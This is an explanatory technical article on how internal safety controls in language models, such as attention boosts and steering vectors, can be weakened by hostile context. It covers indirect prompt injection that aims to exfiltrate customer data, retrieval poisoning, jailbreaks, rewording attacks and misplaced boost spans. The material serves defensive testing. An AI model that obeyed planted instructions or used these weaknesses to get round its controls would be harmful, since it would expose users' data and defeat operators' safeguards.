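# Testing internal AI safety controls against adversarial context

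## Internal controls and the untrusted text they operate on

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An internal control is a safety measure that changes this computation while the model runs, for instance by increasing the influence of one sentence in the instructions. A filter inspects text on its way in or out without changing the computation. Internal controls appeal to developers because most need little or no retraining. But the effect of many of them depends on the other text in the model's input, and some of that text may come from people who want the control to fail.

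Suppose a company runs an assistant for its sales staff. The system prompt (the company's standing instructions) includes a rule to keep customer records private. The engineers don't trust the model to follow the rule every time, so they add an internal control that raises the model's attention to the words of the rule. An employee then asks the assistant to summarise a web page whose author has planted an instruction to send customer records to an outside address.

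When the page is hostile, the control's extra attention may be enough, and the employee gets a summary. But if the page is very long, or full of text that resembles instructions, the rule may have less influence than it had when the engineers tested it. With some kinds of control, the extra attention could even go to the planted instruction. Planted text is a realistic threat. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported weaknesses through which attackers could use it to get at customer data held by Salesforce's AI agents.

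### How a model moves information between words

A model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the earlier layers' outputs. Many internal controls also work by adding something to this sum.

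Each layer of a standard model has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, and attention heads, which are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. So the privacy rule can affect the assistant's answer only through heads that bring information from the rule's tokens to the position where the model is computing the next word.

A head computes three vectors at each position. The query stands for what the current position is looking for, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value for the content that the head will copy over if the match is good. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combined them in the formula that language models still use:

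$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Dividing each sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives an attention logit, the raw score for one token. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1.

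Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens, one each from the privacy rule, the employee's request and the web page. Let $d_k$ be 4 and the query be (1, 1, 1, 1). For simplicity, let each value be a single number, where +1 pushes the answer towards withholding records and −1 towards disclosing them.

| Token from | Key | Query · key | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
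| privacy rule | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | +1 |
| request | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| web page | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −1 |

The output is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × (−1) = 0.58, which favours withholding. In a real model, the values are long vectors and no single head determines whether the model withholds. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 heads in each.

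Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values and output weights determine what it passes on from them. A control can therefore act through the first job (the QK route), the second (the OV route), or both.

### The main kinds of control

Attention steering changes attention logits or weights so that chosen tokens have more or less influence. The company's privacy control uses attention steering. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares other methods that do the same, including PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost.

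A steering vector is a fixed direction that engineers add to a model's internal activations. They usually get it by running the model on examples that show some behaviour and examples that don't, then extracting the direction that separates the two sets of activations. The edit is $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the scaling factor, or dose. In query-space steering, engineers add the vector only to an attention head's queries, so it can act only by changing which tokens the head draws on.

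Some controls act only when a detector triggers them. A refusal vector that is always on makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To avoid this, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's current activation with a stored "condition vector" and adds the refusal vector only when the similarity crosses a threshold. *GAPS* (2026) lists several later methods that use a probe (a small classifier that works on the model's activations) or another controller to trigger or scale the edit.

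Other controls treat text differently depending on its source. The software that runs the model tracks which tokens are trusted (from parties entitled to instruct the model) and which are untrusted (an outsider may have written them). *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses learned attention gates, while *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) applies a fixed edit to everything a tool returns.

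In a simplified mathematical model of a transformer, Guardieiro and colleagues prove that boosting attention to an instruction makes it harder for other text to override the instruction, but that too large a boost also suppresses text the task needs. A very large boost would therefore not settle the privacy case, because an assistant that attends only to the privacy rule cannot summarise a web page.

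### How an outsider's text gets in

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will process while serving someone else. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one of their demonstrations, which was close to the case above, a user let the chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser process the current page, and instructions on the page could affect the model even if the user couldn't see them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a problem of authority, because an external source's text can influence the system's behaviour once it is in the context, even though the source, unlike the user, has no right to direct the system. The security company Zscaler found live sites with hidden text meant to manipulate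 AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Retrieval poisoning attacks a model through the document collection it draws on. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever turns the user's question and every stored text into vectors, picks the few texts most similar to the question, and adds them to the model's context. An attacker who can add texts to the collection, say by editing Wikipedia, can try to make the model give a false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write that a planted text works only if the retriever selects it and the model gives the attacker's answer when it uses the text as context. With five planted texts per question among about 2.7 million clean ones, they got the answer they wanted for 97% of their target questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented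 Generation* (2026) notes that planted texts can also stay in the collection and affect later questions and sessions.

A poisoned document can simply state something false, without containing any instructions. A control that stops a model from following instructions in its documents may therefore do nothing to stop it from relying on false claims in them, so a good score on injection tests is weak evidence of resistance to poisoning.

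An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine, an email account or a command line. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model continues. Injection is more dangerous here because a successful one leads to an action, and every tool result is another chance for an outsider's text to get in. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page that hid a command to upload the file. The plain command worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, where it worked in 26%. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, the rate rose to 56–70% on all of them.

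A language model can't strictly separate a web page from its instructions because the software joins the system prompt, user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's own earlier output into one sequence of tokens. The provider adds tags to mark where each part comes from, but an attacker can choose the words between them, and the same attention heads and layers process the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with databases. A database engine can keep a query strictly separate from the user's input, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. The agency warns that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

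Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool results. This training makes models more likely to follow that order but doesn't guarantee it. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 70 billion parameters system prompts and user messages that contradicted each other, and the models followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time.

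### Three ways the context can change a control

The simplest of these is dilution. Attention weights sum to 1, so any token that gains weight takes it from the others. If the worked example gains a fourth token, from the web page, with a logit of 2 (the same as the rule's) and a value of −1, the rule's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40, even though its logit hasn't changed. The head's output falls from 0.58 to −0.05. A long, innocent page can also dilute a rule, though less efficiently. Zeng and colleagues plotted attention for one prompt on which the model failed to follow the system's instruction, and found it concentrated on the conflicting user text, especially in the later layers. This one example shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often.

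The context can also attract the control to itself. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that query-space steering shifts the logit of token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\,\langle r, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $r$ is the steering vector, $\lambda$ the dose, and $\langle r, k_j\rangle$ the match between the vector and the token's key. The vector is fixed, but the keys come from whatever text is present. Go back to the three tokens in the table and suppose that engineers, working with other texts, have arrived at the steering vector (1, −1, 0, 0) and apply it at a dose of 2. The rule's logit and the request's logit stay where they were. The page's logit rises from 0 to 2, level with the rule, and the head's output drops to zero. The control has worked exactly as designed and has strengthened the wrong token.

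Luo and colleagues found that steering often pulled attention away from the few tokens the model relied on, and did so more when the steering was stronger. They saw this on ordinary reasoning and retrieval tasks with no planted text. An attacker who chooses the words also has some influence over the keys, so hostile text could plausibly do worse, but this inference needs testing. The company's privacy boost is safe from this problem because its bonus goes to the rule's tokens whatever the page contains, but it is still vulnerable to dilution.

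Finally, the context can change whether the control switches on, because the page helps produce the model activations that a detector reads. Planted text may stop the detector from firing when it should, or make it fire when nothing is wrong. In the method of Lee and colleagues, once the condition fires during generation, the refusal vector stays on for all the steps that follow, so a false alarm could deprive the user of the whole answer. Russinovich left the detector out for this reason. If a control is always on, an attacker can't change when it activates, though the context may still dilute or attract it.

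### Who can install a control, and what an attacker can touch

Only whoever runs the model can install these controls, because they change the model's internal values as it runs. Russinovich's method also needs a record of where each tool result begins and ends. A company that uses a closed model through an API can write a system prompt but can't add a steering vector. To use its privacy boost, the company in the example must run an open model itself or find a provider that offers the feature.

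The attacker controls much less. In Russinovich's threat model, the attacker controls only the content of tool results, not the system prompt, the user's message, the tool descriptions, the text-generation settings or any code on the server. The attacker therefore can't lower the steering strength or relabel a web page as trusted. But the weights of open models are public, and Russinovich also published the steering vectors, so the strongest attacker in those tests knows the exact vector and steering strength. Even that attacker can use this knowledge only by writing text that appears in a tool result, and a tester can write the same text first.

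## Checking whether a control acts through attention

Dilution and attraction both work by changing attention weights, so it matters whether a control also depends on changing them. An attention boost clearly does, because changing the weights is all it does. A steering vector is harder to judge because engineers usually add it to the residual stream, which supplies the queries, keys and values of every later attention head and the input of every later feed-forward network. The vector could change which tokens the model attends to, or what the model does with the tokens it would have attended to anyway.

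### The freeze test

A tester can separate these possibilities by letting the control run while holding attention still. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts without the control, and record how often it shows the behaviour of interest, such as refusing.
2. Run it on the same prompts with the control. The difference between the two rates is the control's whole effect.
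3. Run it with the control again, but make every attention head use the weights it would have had without the control.
4. Work out how much of the effect survives.

If $B$ is the rate of the behaviour in each run, then

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{B_{\text{frozen}} - B_{\text{off}}}{B_{\text{on}} - B_{\text{off}}}$$

A share near 1 means that the control works mainly through the OV route (what the heads pass on) or the feed-forward networks, and hardly needs to change which tokens the model attends to. A share near 0 means that it works through the QK route, so an outsider who can influence the attention weights can probably influence the control.

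In step 3, the tester runs the model twice for every new token, because a controlled model soon writes different text from an uncontrolled one, and attention weights from one text don't fit another. The tester first runs the model with the control off and stores the attention weights for the text so far. The tester then runs it with the control on, swaps in the stored weights at every layer, and takes the next token from this second pass. The tester adds that token to the text and repeats both passes.

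### What freezing does to refusal steering

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran this test on refusal vectors in three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B). They built each vector from the average difference between the model's activations on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. Adding the vector made the models refuse nearly every harmless request. Subtracting it made them comply with 80–85% of harmful requests, up from 4% or less.

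Most of this survived the freeze. The largest loss came when the team subtracted the vector in Llama 3.2 3B. Compliance with harmful requests had risen from 2% to 85%, and with frozen attention it was 70%, so about 82% of the effect was left. Across the three models and both directions of steering, freezing moved the rates by an average of 8.83 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of the whole effect. Cheng and colleagues also blocked other routes for comparison:

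| What they blocked | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Changes to the attention weights | 8.83 |
| Changes to the attention values | 64.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward networks | 45.17 |

These losses can't be added together because they overlap. Changing one layer's values also changes the input to later feed-forward networks. But the gap between the top row and the others is wide.

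The team reached a similar result by tracing circuits. They treated the model as a network of edges, each running from one component's output to another's input, and used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributed to the steered answer. Around 10% of the edges from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the model's next-token scores. Of the most important edges, none led into queries or keys in Gemma, compared with 7.5% in Llama and 5.8% in Qwen. Many less important edges did lead into queries, and edges into queries made up over a third of the full circuit in Llama and Qwen. The QK route therefore carries some of the effect in these models, but not much of the refusal.

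*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some evidence for another behaviour, using a vector that improves mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the second-to-last layer, the vector's benefit came through the values and was largely independent of changes in attention patterns. However, a vector at that depth can redirect attention in only one remaining layer, and engineers usually steer in the middle of a model. Cheng and colleagues did steer there, but they tested only refusal, at one layer per model. A developer using a different vector would need to repeat the test.

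### Why the value route gives the same push on any text

The steering vector can have a steady effect through the values because attention weights sum to 1. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, $x_j$ the activation of token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ the matrix that turns an activation into what the head passes on. If engineers add the vector $s$ at dose $\alpha$ to every token, the head's output is

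$$\sum_j a_{ij}(x_j + \alpha s)W_{OV} = \sum_j a_{ij}x_jW_{OV} + \alpha\, sW_{OV}$$

The last term has no $a_{ij}$ because every token receives the same addition, so it does not depend on which tokens the head attends to.

In the privacy example, the head's output in favour of withholding records was 0.58, and it fell to −0.05 when the web page gained an extra token that competed with the rule. If a steering vector adds 0.5 to the value of every token, the outputs become 1.08 and 0.45. The extra token still lowers the output by 0.63, but the vector adds its full 0.5 in both cases.

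Real models complicate this slightly because they rescale each token's activation to a standard size before attention. Tokens with large activations then carry a smaller copy of the vector. Cheng and colleagues include the rescaling in their derivation and find that the direction of the contribution is still the same for every input, while its size depends on the text. An attacker could therefore conceivably use the rescaling to shrink the contribution, but not to reverse it.

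The argument also holds only if the vector is added to every token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies steering that begins at the last token of the prompt and stops after a short span, sometimes after that one token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout, and did less harm to the model's general abilities. But steering a single token changes that token's key and value, so it affects later positions only to the extent that they attend to that token. If the token's share of attention falls from 0.20 to 0.05, its contribution through the values falls by three quarters.

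The freeze test therefore misses one way a control can depend on attention. It blocks changes in attention that the control causes, but not the attention that the control relies on. A vector on one token could act entirely through that token's value, get a perfect score on the test, and still lose most of its influence when a long web page draws attention elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu didn't test this with hostile text. A tester should check which tokens a control touches before drawing strong conclusions from a high share.

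### Steering that acts only through attention

Query-space steering always scores zero on the freeze test. A head uses its queries only to compute attention weights, so changing the queries has no effect once the tester freezes those weights.

The method comes from *DISCO* (2025), which proves that adding a fixed vector to every key instead would leave the attention weights unchanged. This would shift all the logits at a given position by the same amount, which does not change the softmax output.

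Steering the queries with vector $r$ at dose $\lambda$ shifts each token's logit by the amount $\delta_j$ given earlier. Subtracting the shift for token $b$ from the shift for token $a$ gives the change in the gap between them:

$$\Delta_{ab} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\langle r,\; k_a - k_b\rangle$$

The ratio of the two attention weights changes by a factor of $e^{\Delta_{ab}}$. If $a$ is a safety notice and $b$ is a sentence on a web page, whoever wrote the page has influenced one of the two keys in the difference.

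In an invented example, an attention head reads a safety notice, an injected sentence that resembles the notice, and the rest of the text. Their unnormalised weights ($e^{\text{logit}}$) are 2, 1 and 7 respectively. The engineers' vector matches the notice well and raises its logit by 2, but it happens to match the injected sentence better and raises that logit by 3.

| Text | Weight before | Share before | Logit shift | Weight after | Share after |
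|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 14.8 | 0.35 |
| Injected look-alike | 1 | 0.10 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.48 |
| Everything else | 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.17 |

The notice has gained attention, but the look-alike has gained more, going from half the notice's share to more than a third above it. A developer who monitors only the notice would think the control was working. The gap formula gives the same result. The notice's logit has fallen by 1 relative to the look-alike's, so the ratio of the notice's share to the look-alike's has fallen by a factor of $e$, from 2 to 0.74. Without the look-alike, the same steering would have raised the notice's share from 0.22 to 0.68, so testing on clean pages would not reveal the problem.

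### Steering that protects the important tokens

Luo and colleagues call this kind of shift attention rerouting, and they measured how it harms ordinary work. For each head, they defined the focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of the attention, and the tail tokens as the rest. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. When steering drew attention away from them, the model could miss facts in the prompt. In one case, a steered Llama 3.1 8B replied to a maths problem that the cost of the pizza was missing, although the prompt stated it.

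Removing whatever part of the vector changes the gaps would prevent the harmful rerouting, but it would also stop the vector from steering the model. By the formula above, a vector at right angles to every key difference leaves all the attention weights unchanged. Luo and colleagues tried a partial version, removing only the main directions along which keys vary. Removing directions that held as little as 20% of the variance largely eliminated the steering effect. The harmful rerouting overlaps heavily with the rerouting that steers the model, so a developer can't simply block all rerouting without losing the steering.

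Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is more selective. They ran the model without steering on 4,000 ordinary examples (maths problems, instructions, common-sense questions and stories) and collected the key differences between focus and tail tokens. They then removed from the steering vector the few directions that account for 90% of those differences, measured by squared size. They corrected the vector only in the 20% of attention heads where the original disturbed the focus–tail gap most. The corrected vector can still shift attention among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens.

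On Llama 3.1 8B, SKOP kept over 95% of the original steering effect. The model scored 46.1 for truthful and informative answers without steering, 66.1 with ordinary query-space steering and 65.9 with SKOP. Ordinary steering cut accuracy on school maths problems from 75.2% to 22.5%, while SKOP kept it at 66.6%. In a long-text test, Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched about 16,000 tokens for a hidden fact. It followed the format 36.4% of the time and found the fact 72.6% of the time with ordinary steering, compared with 71.6% and 88.2% with SKOP. This is an encouraging sign that SKOP can resist dilution, though the test covered only one model and one formatting rule, and the filler text wasn't hostile.

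SKOP may not prevent attraction. It protects the boundary between focus and tail tokens, but a planted sentence that resembles a safety notice may well draw enough attention to be in the focus group itself. The correction doesn't stop steering from moving attention between focus tokens, and Luo and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining steering effect comes from such movement. The look-alike could therefore overtake the notice even while SKOP keeps both well ahead of the filler. This is an inference from SKOP's design, and it would be easy to test.

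### How a control can pass and still fail

Refusal steering did well on the freeze test, and its push through the values has a fixed direction, but it could still fail against hostile text. A push of constant size can have very different results depending on the starting point, which the text determines.

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses a request whenever an internal refusal score is above 0. A plain harmful request scores 5, and the same request scores 1 when disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training). Engineers find that the model refuses too many harmless requests, so they add a vector that lowers every score by 2. The model still refuses the plain harmful request, which now scores 3, but complies with the disguised one, which scores −1. The vector lowered both scores by the same amount, so these different outcomes don't require any change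 in attention weights.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared five ways of steering four models away from over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used versions of each method designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests, in most cases by including such requests, paired with refusals, in the training examples. They measured safety as one minus a separate classifier's harmfulness score for the answers, first on plain harmful requests and then on 100 such requests combined with each of 25 jailbreak prompts.

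| Model | Safety on plain harmful requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Safety under jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

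The ranges cover the five methods. On plain requests, steering mostly left safety unchanged and sometimes improved it slightly. Under jailbreaks, it lowered safety in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who checked only that the steered model still refused plain harmful requests would have missed this drop. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to lose the most safety under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé saw a similar weakness in vectors meant to keep a model faithful to the documents in its context.

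To explain the losses, they plotted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B at one layer. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would then also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation fits the measured losses, though a two-dimensional plot of one layer doesn't prove it.

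A vector can cause this problem without targeting refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With two simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised it by more than 30 points and the worst by 57, while others lowered it by as much as 50. The overlap between the vector and the model's own refusal direction predicted the result better than the name of the trait, which was a poor guide. Under one of the templates, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It explained almost nothing in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part, the vectors had less effect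 on jailbreaks. Measuring the overlap is a quick check for a developer to make before any attack testing, at least on models above 3 billion parameters.

### When small changes of wording are enough

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could defeat a steering vector just by rewording a question. They steered five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, towards personas such as conscientiousness, and asked them yes-or-no questions. Three automatic attacks swapped synonyms, altered characters or replaced words with a language model's suggestions. Each attack searched for wording that made the intended answer unlikely, but the meaning had to stay close to the original.

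In the worst case, the share of questions on which steering pushed towards the intended answer fell from 74% to 10%. This was with one method of extracting the vector, on one persona, in Qwen3 14B. Other combinations lost little or nothing, often because steering had pushed the right way only about half the time to begin with. The measure compares steered and unsteered answers to the same reworded question, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop. None of the four extraction methods was consistently robust. Extracting the vector from reworded questions partly helped in some of the larger models.

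These attacks edited the user's question and could see the steered model's answer probabilities as they searched. Someone planting a web page would usually have neither advantage, although an attacker could rehearse on a public copy of an open model. The results show how far a determined search can get, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will break a vector by accident. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that vectors for logical reasoning stayed effective when GPT-4.5 paraphrased the instructions without trying to defeat them. Testing with such paraphrases therefore can't replace testing that searches for failures.

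*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers a possible reason why a mere rewording matters so much. The standard way of building a steering vector leaves small components along "sharp" directions, where a tiny push can cause a large, erratic change that depends on the input. Steering along these directions alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. Removing them from a vector barely altered its direction or length, but typically reduced the curvature of the model's response about fourfold. Two nearly identical vectors can therefore differ considerably in how steady their effects are.

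None of these studies of jailbreaks and rewording froze the attention weights, and Cheng and colleagues didn't run the freeze test with injected text. Their prompts were plain requests, harmful or harmless, with no web page or tool result competing for attention. Attention may still matter a great deal to refusal steering once an attacker adds text, even if it matters little on plain requests. A tester can find out by repeating the procedure with the hostile text in every run, including the one that supplies the frozen weights. If the share of the control's effect that survives freezing is well below its value on clean prompts, the control depends more on attention under attack. If the control has no effect under attack even without freezing, the share can't be calculated, but the control's failure is the more important finding.

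## Calculating how added text changes an attention boost

An attention boost changes attention weights by a known rule, so a tester can calculate much of added text's effect on the boost before running any attack. The calculation requires only the weight an attention head gives to the instruction and the weight it gives to everything else. The tester can also use it to identify when a boost would strengthen the attack.

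### Four ways to boost an instruction

Each of these methods starts from a marked span, the part of the context the model should attend to more. In the privacy example, the span is the rule about customer records.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, the oldest of the four. PASTA cuts the attention weight of every unmarked token to a hundredth, then rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. This has the same effect as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 before rescaling. It does this only in selected heads, which the team chose by steering each head on its own and measuring performance on several tasks. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best, and steering every head worked less well. The average score across four kinds of task rose from 67 with a plain prompt to 86, even when the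 team chose the heads using other tasks.

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) sets a target share of attention for the marked span instead of searching for heads to boost. Its method, SpotLight, measures the span's share in each head and boosts it only if it is below the target. InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, is simpler and adds a constant $B$ to the logits of the instruction's tokens in every head of every layer.

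*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which edits the keys of the marked tokens instead. SEKA is much faster because it can use the fastest attention software, which never stores the full table of weights that PASTA has to edit. On prompts averaging about 4,400 tokens, PASTA added 1.03 seconds per prompt and SEKA added 0.03.

| Method | Added to the logit | Tokens changed | Heads |
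|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | $\log 0.01$ | unmarked | selected |
| SpotLight | $\log(\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi)$, if $\psi$ is below the target | marked | all |
| InstABoost | $B$ | marked | all |
| SEKA (simplified) | $g\,q^{\top}Pk/\sqrt{d_k}$ | marked | selected |

$\psi$ is the marked span's current share of attention. In the last row, $q$ is the query, $k$ is the token's key, $P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key along certain directions, and $g$ is the dose.

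### How much hostile text cancels a boost

Let $m$ be the total unnormalised weight ($e^{\text{logit}}$) of the instruction's tokens, and let $k$ now stand for the total weight of everything else. Softmax gives the instruction a share of $m/(m+k)$. Adding $B$ to each of its logits multiplies $m$ by $e^B$, so the share becomes

$$\text{share} = \frac{m e^B}{m e^B + k}$$

If $m$ is 1 and $k$ is 4, the privacy rule has a share of 0.20. A fourfold boost ($e^B = 4$, so $B$ is about 1.39) raises it to 0.50. If a hostile page then adds 8 to $k$, the rule's share is 1/13, or about 0.08, without the boost and 4/16, or 0.25, with it. The boosted share is only slightly higher than the 0.20 the rule had with neither the boost nor the hostile text.

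Added text completely cancels the boost when its total weight reaches $k(e^B - 1)$, which is 12 in this example. An attacker could reach that total with 1,200 tokens of weight 0.01 or 12 tokens of weight 1. Total weight grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.7. A short passage that matches the query well can therefore cancel as much of the boost as a very long passage that matches it poorly.

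The engineers could restore the rule's share of attention to 0.50 with a twelvefold boost, but the ordinary text on the page would then get only 0.17, down from 0.50 on the clean page. If they kept the same boost for clean pages, the rule would take 0.75 of the attention there, so a constant boost set for hostile pages may be too strong for everyday work.

These figures describe one head at one position. The same page might add a lot of weight in one head and almost none in another, so a tester should measure $m$ and $k$ across the model. Hostile text can also change $m$. If the rule comes before the page, its keys stay the same, because tokens attend only to earlier text. But the query comes from a later position that attends to the page, so the page can change the query and therefore the rule's logits.

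### What SpotLight's target guarantees

SpotLight should cope better with dilution because its boost grows as the instruction's share shrinks. However, the formula, which is the same in both papers, doesn't enforce the target as a minimum share, as Guardieiro and colleagues say it does. With a target of 0.5 and a starting share of 1/13, SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weight by 0.5 ÷ (1/13), raising it from 1 to 6.5. The other text's weight stays at 12, so the instruction's share after rescaling is 6.5/18.5, or about 0.35.

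Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the general result in an appendix:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi}$$

When SpotLight boosts a span, the new share is therefore between $\psi_{\text{target}}/(1+\psi_{\text{target}})$ and the target. At the target of 0.1 that Guardieiro and colleagues use in their main experiments, the share is between 0.091 and 0.1, so the shortfall hardly matters. At a target of 0.5, it is between 0.33 and 0.5. They also prove that SpotLight can suppress useful context, but they assume that the share reaches the target, so they overstate the suppression at high targets.

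The lower limit still helps against dilution. The table compares SpotLight, at a target of 0.5, to a constant fourfold boost, using the same clean and hostile pages as before.

| | Clean page: rule | Clean page: other text | Hostile page: rule | Hostile page: ordinary text | Hostile page: added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Constant boost | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
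| SpotLight | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The hostile text halves the rule's share of attention under the constant boost but barely changes it under SpotLight, which keeps the share at 0.33 or above however much text the attacker adds. The ordinary text loses attention to both the rule and the hostile text, so an attacker who can't override the rule might still ruin the summary.

### When the injection falls inside the marked span

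So far, the boost has applied only to the rule. Now suppose an injected command also falls inside the marked span. The rule has a weight of 1, the injected command has a weight of 2, and the remaining text has a weight of 4.

| Text | Share without a boost | Fourfold boost on the rule only | Fourfold boost on the rule and the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Injection | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
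| Everything else | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The boost makes the rule twice as prominent as the injection if the boundary is in the right place. If the boundary is misplaced, the injection gets half of all the attention, and a stronger boost raises that share toward two thirds.

SpotLight would fail differently, because it counts the injection towards its target. The rule and the injection together already have 0.43 of the attention, so a target of 0.5 produces only a tiny boost. The rule ends up with 0.16, compared with 0.37 if the boundary had been correct. At a target of 0.1, SpotLight wouldn't boost the span.

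Security therefore depends on marking the right span, and ordinary software could easily get this wrong. Zhang and colleagues mark the span with emphasis markers such as asterisks, while Li, Niu and colleagues use double asterisks, which their software removes after finding the span. Many documents use double asterisks for bold text. If the software looks for markers after adding a web page to the prompt, the page's author can choose what gets boosted. SpotLight's experiments used instruction tags or a fixed introductory sentence, and a page could copy either. For some tasks, Venkateswaran and Contractor also had another language model rewrite the prompts to separate instructions from the rest. If a page were hostile, that model might list the injection among the instructions. The researchers prepared the prompts themselves, so we can't tell from their results how often these errors would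 happen in a deployed product.

InstABoost boosts a fixed number of tokens at the start of the context, so text on a page can't get the boost by copying a marker. But companies often build system prompts from templates. If the software inserts a customer's name, notes from an earlier session or a policy from a shared wiki, an outsider may be able to add text to the boosted span. The count can also become wrong if the software shortens the prompt after counting its tokens.

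Operators will sometimes boost untrusted text on purpose. Venkateswaran and Contractor boosted the facts needed for each answer, which improved question answering by an average of 10%. They suggest that users could prioritise particular data sources in the same way. A user who marks a retrieved report as important would also boost any command planted in it. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising adversarial text to future work.

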